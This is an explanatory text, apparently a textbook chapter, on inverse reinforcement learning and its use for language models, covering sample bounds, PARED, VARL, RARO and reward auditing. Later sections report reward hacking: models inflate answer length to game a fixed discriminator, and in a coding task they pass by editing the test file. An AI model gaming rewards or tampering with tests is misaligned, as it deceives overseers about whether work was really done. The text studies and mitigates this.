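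The AceIRL algorithm keeps an upper limit on the error in each estimated reward, and this limit shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. It then plans a route through the places where reducing this uncertainty would help most, ignoring those that no plausibly optimal policy would visit. In the worst case, AceIRL needs about as many samples as a learner with a simulator, but it needs fewer when the expert's actions are much better than the alternatives. In simulations, it significantly outperformed simpler exploration strategies.

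### When the reward has to work elsewhere

Questions in one environment can't reveal the shaping part of the reward, so a sample bound for transfer must either assume that the shaping does no harm or include a separate error term for it, as Villin and colleagues' bound does. Metelli and colleagues (2021) assume that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the new one. The two-state world and its rewired version break this assumption, because a reward for pressing the expert's usual buttons is feasible only in the original.

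The transfer test used a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the middle, which blocked the agent 80% of the time during learning. Behavioural cloning did well when this rate stayed the same but got worse as the rate fell towards zero, while the learned reward led to an optimal policy each time. The rewards in this test depended only on the state, not on the action taken.

Zhao and colleagues also give transfer guarantees, which need more data the less similar the two environments are.

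### From a bound to a budget

Sample bounds are more useful for comparing how different targets affect the number of demonstrations needed than for setting that number. In the calculation for Abbeel and Ng's grid, reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 0.1% raises the number by only 50%, while halving the permitted error quadruples it. Because the bounds count demonstrations and exploration separately, we can also use them to tell when a simulator would save more of the expert's time than a better algorithm.

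Some guarantees hold only when the error ε is far smaller than anyone needs. Zhao and colleagues' theorem for a learner that explores actively requires ε to be at most H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶. For the five-by-five grid and runs of ten steps, that is 10⁻²¹, and the number of runs grows as 1/ε². This condition probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem, but it means that nobody can use the theorem to decide how long to explore such a grid.

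Counting demonstrations can also be misleading when they come from only a few people. The Pittsburgh study had thousands of trips but only 25 drivers. If drivers' preferences differ, more trips by the same 25 make the estimate of their preferences more precise but add little information about everyone else. Most of the bounds treat demonstrations as independent samples from one policy, so they don't account for this.

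For a particular task, a learning curve is a better guide. The engineer trains on a quarter, half and then all of the training demonstrations, and each time measures how well the learned reward predicts demonstrations by people who aren't in the training data. If the curve is still rising, more demonstrations should help. If it has levelled off at a poor result, the problem is more likely to be in the features, the dynamics or the model of the expert. A good result shows only that the reward predicts behaviour in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded.

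## Language models: learning a reward from example answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so IRL applies to text directly. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics just add that token to the text. A demonstration is an example answer written by a person or a stronger model.

The learner therefore has an exact model of the dynamics, which removes the kind of error that made Crusher stop so often. It can also start from the middle of any demonstration, which a walking robot can't do. In a conversation, however, the user's replies are part of the environment, so the learner's model of the dynamics is exact only within a single answer.

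The other difficulties remain. Suppose an expert who is asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 80% of the time and "It's Paris" 20% of the time. With η = 1 and no discounting, the first answer's total reward is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than the second's. We can't tell from the data how each total divides among the tokens, or whether both totals should be higher by the same amount. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward becomes unique only if we already know the reward of one reference answer, like the anchor action in the sepsis example. This ambiguity doesn't matter for a model that only has to answer the prompt it is given.

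Zeng and colleagues also point out that the usual model of choice assumes a complete list of the available answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Writers don't compare them all, and a computer can't add up that many probabilities one by one. The learner has to generate sample answers instead, which is slow.

The main argument for learning a reward is that it still works when the dynamics change and copied actions don't. With language models the dynamics never change, so the reward has to help in some other way, such as by improving answers to new prompts. It also has to do better than supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text and adjusts the model to make the demonstrated tokens more probable.

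### Fine-tuning with an extra term

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn to text. For each token in the demonstrations, their method minimises

−log π(a | s) + λ[log π(a | s) + v(s) − γv(s′)]²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the grid-world section's formula for a soft-optimal expert's reward, with η = 1 and a deterministic next state. The method therefore fits the demonstrations while keeping the implied rewards small. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning.

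A language model gives every possible next token a score, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so fine-tuning ignores the scores' overall level. The extra term uses that level through the soft value v(s), which depends on both the level and the differences. The term therefore links the scores at one position to those at the next.

This takes little extra time. On the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning. Generating new text for each update would have added 443 milliseconds, and in a test on maths problems it made answers more varied but hardly more accurate. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that accuracy barely improved because a model can't delete a wrong token, so generating text doesn't teach it to recover from mistakes.

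On summarisation, translation and maths, the method slightly improved the quality of answers and often made them more varied. The improvements were larger when the demonstrations were few or long. With the smallest sets of news summaries, the results of fine-tuning got worse as training continued, while those of IQ-Learn did not.

The learned rewards were less convincing. On answers the model wrote itself, the reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a measure of word overlap between a summary and its reference, but only 0.17 with whether a maths answer was correct. These figures come from a version that also trained on some of the model's own answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that correctness depends only on the final number, so most of the answer doesn't affect it. The reward seems to have reflected an answer's similarity to the demonstrations better than its correctness.

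### PARED: eight features and a classifier

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, wanted a reward that people could read. Their method, PARED, uses eight named features to calculate one reward for each whole answer. Although the title refers to imitating humans, the demonstrations in the experiments came from AI models. For the main dataset, GPT-5.1 answered each of 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once for children.

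The first step is to measure eight features of each answer. Another AI model scores the answer's helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Five more features are the proportions of the text that belong to different topics, which an algorithm finds from the words used. The last feature is length.

The second step is to fit a discriminator that estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration and not the model's own:

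D = σ(w·z + b)

Here z contains the eight features, their squares and the products of each pair, which makes 44 numbers. Training fits the weights w and the constant b to the data, and σ converts the result to a probability. Each audience has its own discriminator, so length or harmlessness can count differently for children than for other audiences.

The reward is log D, so an answer with D = 0.2 gets −1.61 and one with D = 0.8 gets −0.22. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to increase this reward, with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

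As the model changes, PARED keeps refitting the discriminator, giving half the weight to the original data and half to recent answers and the matching demonstrations. Even the best discriminator can only guess if and only if the demonstrations and the model's answers have the same average for each of the 44 numbers. PARED thus descends from Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

### Telling experts apart from good answers

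Before training any model, Wiliński and colleagues tested whether the discriminator could choose between answers by fitting it to separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B. On new data, it scored a random GPT-5.1 answer above a random GPT-OSS-20B answer 83.3% of the time for adults and 91.0% for children (AUCs of 0.833 and 0.910).

GPT-OSS-20B then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the discriminator picked the best. An AI judge preferred this answer to a randomly chosen alternative only 58.2% of the time, excluding ties.

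Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too similar for the choice to matter much. Another reason may be that much of what the discriminator had learned was how to recognise GPT-5.1, which doesn't help it choose between answers by another model. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the instructions for the demonstrations and one without, the discriminator's AUC fell to 0.676, from 0.875 on the original task with both audiences combined.

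### Does the reward improve on fine-tuning?

The main experiments used 4,000 demonstrations to train two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3-4B. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the same model before training. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, here a demonstration and an answer from Qwen. "Scores only" means maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

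| Method | Qwen, from the original | Qwen, after fine-tuning | Gemma, from the original | Gemma, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | – | 50.1% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% | 47.1% | 54.2% |
| Scores only | 72.4% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 75.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% | 51.7% | 61.8% |

For Qwen, PARED worked best after fine-tuning, where it added nearly seven percentage points. Maximising the scores alone made the fine-tuned model worse. This suggests that fine-tuning had not used all the useful information in the demonstrations about how to balance the features.

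Without fine-tuning first, PARED did no better than maximising two of its eight features. This simpler method requires prompts but no demonstrated answers, because an AI model with 27 billion parameters provides the feature scores. On Gemma, it beat PARED by 14 points or more from both starting points.

PARED was more useful when demonstrations were scarce. With 500 demonstrations, fine-tuned Qwen won 57.9% of comparisons, while PARED won 64.6% when it started from the original model and 65.5% when it started from the fine-tuned one. But PARED also learned from the evaluator's scores, so the gain can't be attributed solely to inferring a reward instead of copying the demonstrations.

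In another test, with different prompts and with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, the win rates against the original model were 56.1% for fine-tuning and 71.7% for PARED. Wiliński and colleagues describe this and the Gemma experiment as tests of transfer, but they fitted new discriminators in both, so the training method transferred, not a learned reward.

All these results depend on a single AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compared each pair of answers in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as a tie. This reduces position bias but not any bias towards a certain style or length. It is also unclear why PARED improved the fine-tuned Qwen model, because the distribution of the model's features moved further from the demonstrations during training.

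### When the model exploits the reward

A learned reward is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted to, and reinforcement learning changes the answers the model gives. Wiliński and colleagues demonstrated this problem by fitting the discriminator once and keeping it fixed while they trained the fine-tuned Qwen model.

The average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The weights explain why. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the discriminator for adults had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens therefore adds

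2.57 × (0.72 − 0.28) + 2.75 × (0.72² − 0.28²) ≈ 2.4

to w·z, ignoring the products with other features. This multiplies the odds that an answer is a demonstration by about ten. By the end, the AUC had fallen to 0.076, so the model's answers nearly always scored higher than the expert's. Yet the judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 58.1% of the time, well below the 79.0% for fine-tuning alone.

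With refitting, the average length stayed near 650 tokens and the model reached 85.8%. Once the model usually gives long answers, a new discriminator no longer uses length as a sign of the expert. As with GAIL, though, the final reward is probably poor for training another model.

Removing length from the features also prevented the problem. The fixed and refitted versions then won 83.7% and 84.6%. Starting from the original model, PARED won 84.6% without length and 72.1% with it. These two figures come from separate rounds of judging, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Someone has to suspect a feature before removing it, though, and a readable reward makes a suspect feature easier to spot.

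Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, had similar trouble with length when they trained a model to write stories. A discriminator that read whole stories relied heavily on how long they were, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training more stable.

They also used a discriminator to stop a model from exploiting a different reward. In their method, VARL, an automatic check scores an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the reward is this score multiplied by the discriminator's output, D. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code but could also pass by editing the test file. About 10% of the demonstrations contained this cheat.

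If 90% of the model's passing answers cheat, edited test files are nine times as common among its answers as among the demonstrations. The best discriminator then gives a cheating answer a D of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one 0.9, so cheating gets a ninth of the reward for solving the puzzle. In the experiment, models that were fine-tuned and then trained on the check alone cheated more than 96% of the time. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles that the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

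### Learning what is correct

VARL needs the automatic check. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs with the discriminator alone, it learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but didn't fix more bugs. Adding the check raised the success rate from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits small. A discriminator can learn what a typical fix looks like directly from demonstrations, but learning why the fix works requires understanding the program.

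*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) had more success with demonstrations alone. Its method, RARO, gives a critic both the expert's answer and the model's answer. The critic writes out its reasoning, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The model earns a reward when the critic mistakes the model's answer for the expert's, and a smaller one for a tie. A single language model plays both roles and improves at both.

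| Task | Fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General maths | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not possible |

RARO's critic compares two answers side by side and writes out its reasoning, whereas VARL's discriminator takes one answer and outputs a number. This probably explains much of the difference between the two methods. On general maths with a smaller model, RARO scored 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for fine-tuning. RARO's score fell to 35.9% without the critic's written reasoning and to 36.9% without the side-by-side comparison. Comparing answers helps in maths because two answers that disagree usually can't both be right.

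These results are among the best evidence that a learned reward can generalise better than imitation, because the test problems were new. Puzzles like making 24 suit IRL because checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so the reward is simpler than the policy. The comparison with fine-tuning isn't entirely fair, because the demonstrations contained only final answers. The fine-tuned model therefore learned to answer immediately, while RARO's model could reason first. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations before fine-tuning raised the maths score from 42.3% to 48.6% but lowered the number puzzle score to 12.5%.

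RARO's reward is also much harder to inspect than PARED's 44 weights, because it is the output of a language model that keeps changing. Cai and colleagues leave the task of making the reward more interpretable to future work.

### Recovering the reward of a trained model

The expert can also be a language model whose training goal we want to infer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually fit a reward to people's comparisons between answers, then train a model to maximise that reward. Outsiders can see the model's answers but not the reward.

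Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether IRL could recover such a reward when they already knew it. They trained two very small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier in place of human judgements. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained model's answers above the untrained model's. This reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of a text.

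The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% and 89% of test sentences as toxic or non-toxic, slightly more than the original reward did. They can therefore detect toxicity, but the difference in accuracy means they aren't exact copies of the original.

Retraining with the recovered reward is a more practical test. For the smaller model, the probability of a toxic continuation was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, it fell only slightly, from 23.7% to 22.2% with the original reward and 22.3% with the recovered one.

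When the original training had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward was no better than chance, and retraining with it raised the share of toxic outputs to 16.5%. Someone who didn't know the original reward would struggle to tell whether the IRL method had failed or the model had never learned its goal.

Even when recovery worked, the data did not determine a single reward. Eight rewards from different stages of the same run all classified sentences well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because users can choose the reward that suits them. That may be useful for training a new model, but it doesn't show which reward the original model learned.

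Some of the same researchers later addressed this with Bayesian IRL in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025). They divided the data into five parts and used the posterior from each part as the prior for the next.

The posterior narrowed with every part, which made the reward safer to use. A model trained on the average reward after the first part exploited it by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-thought, so its text avoided toxic words but made less sense. The rewards from later parts reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did, without these problems.

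The inferred reward can be wrong even when the posterior is narrow, because the true reward may not be a weighted sum of the chosen features. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and how unusual the text is compared with the training data. This makes the uncertainty useful as a warning about unfamiliar texts, but the correlation is weak evidence that the model of the reward is correct, because uncertainty about a weighted sum generally grows as the features become more extreme.

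The method worked less well for helpfulness, which is harder to define than toxicity. The recovered reward scored the trained model's answer higher in 72.5% of pairs for a model with one billion parameters and 72.9% for one with eight billion.

The researchers in both studies knew the goal they were looking for and chose suitable prompts. For a model with an unknown goal, Joselowitz and colleagues advise choosing prompts that bring out the property of interest. An auditor who tests only for toxicity could therefore miss a goal that affects the model's answers only on other subjects.
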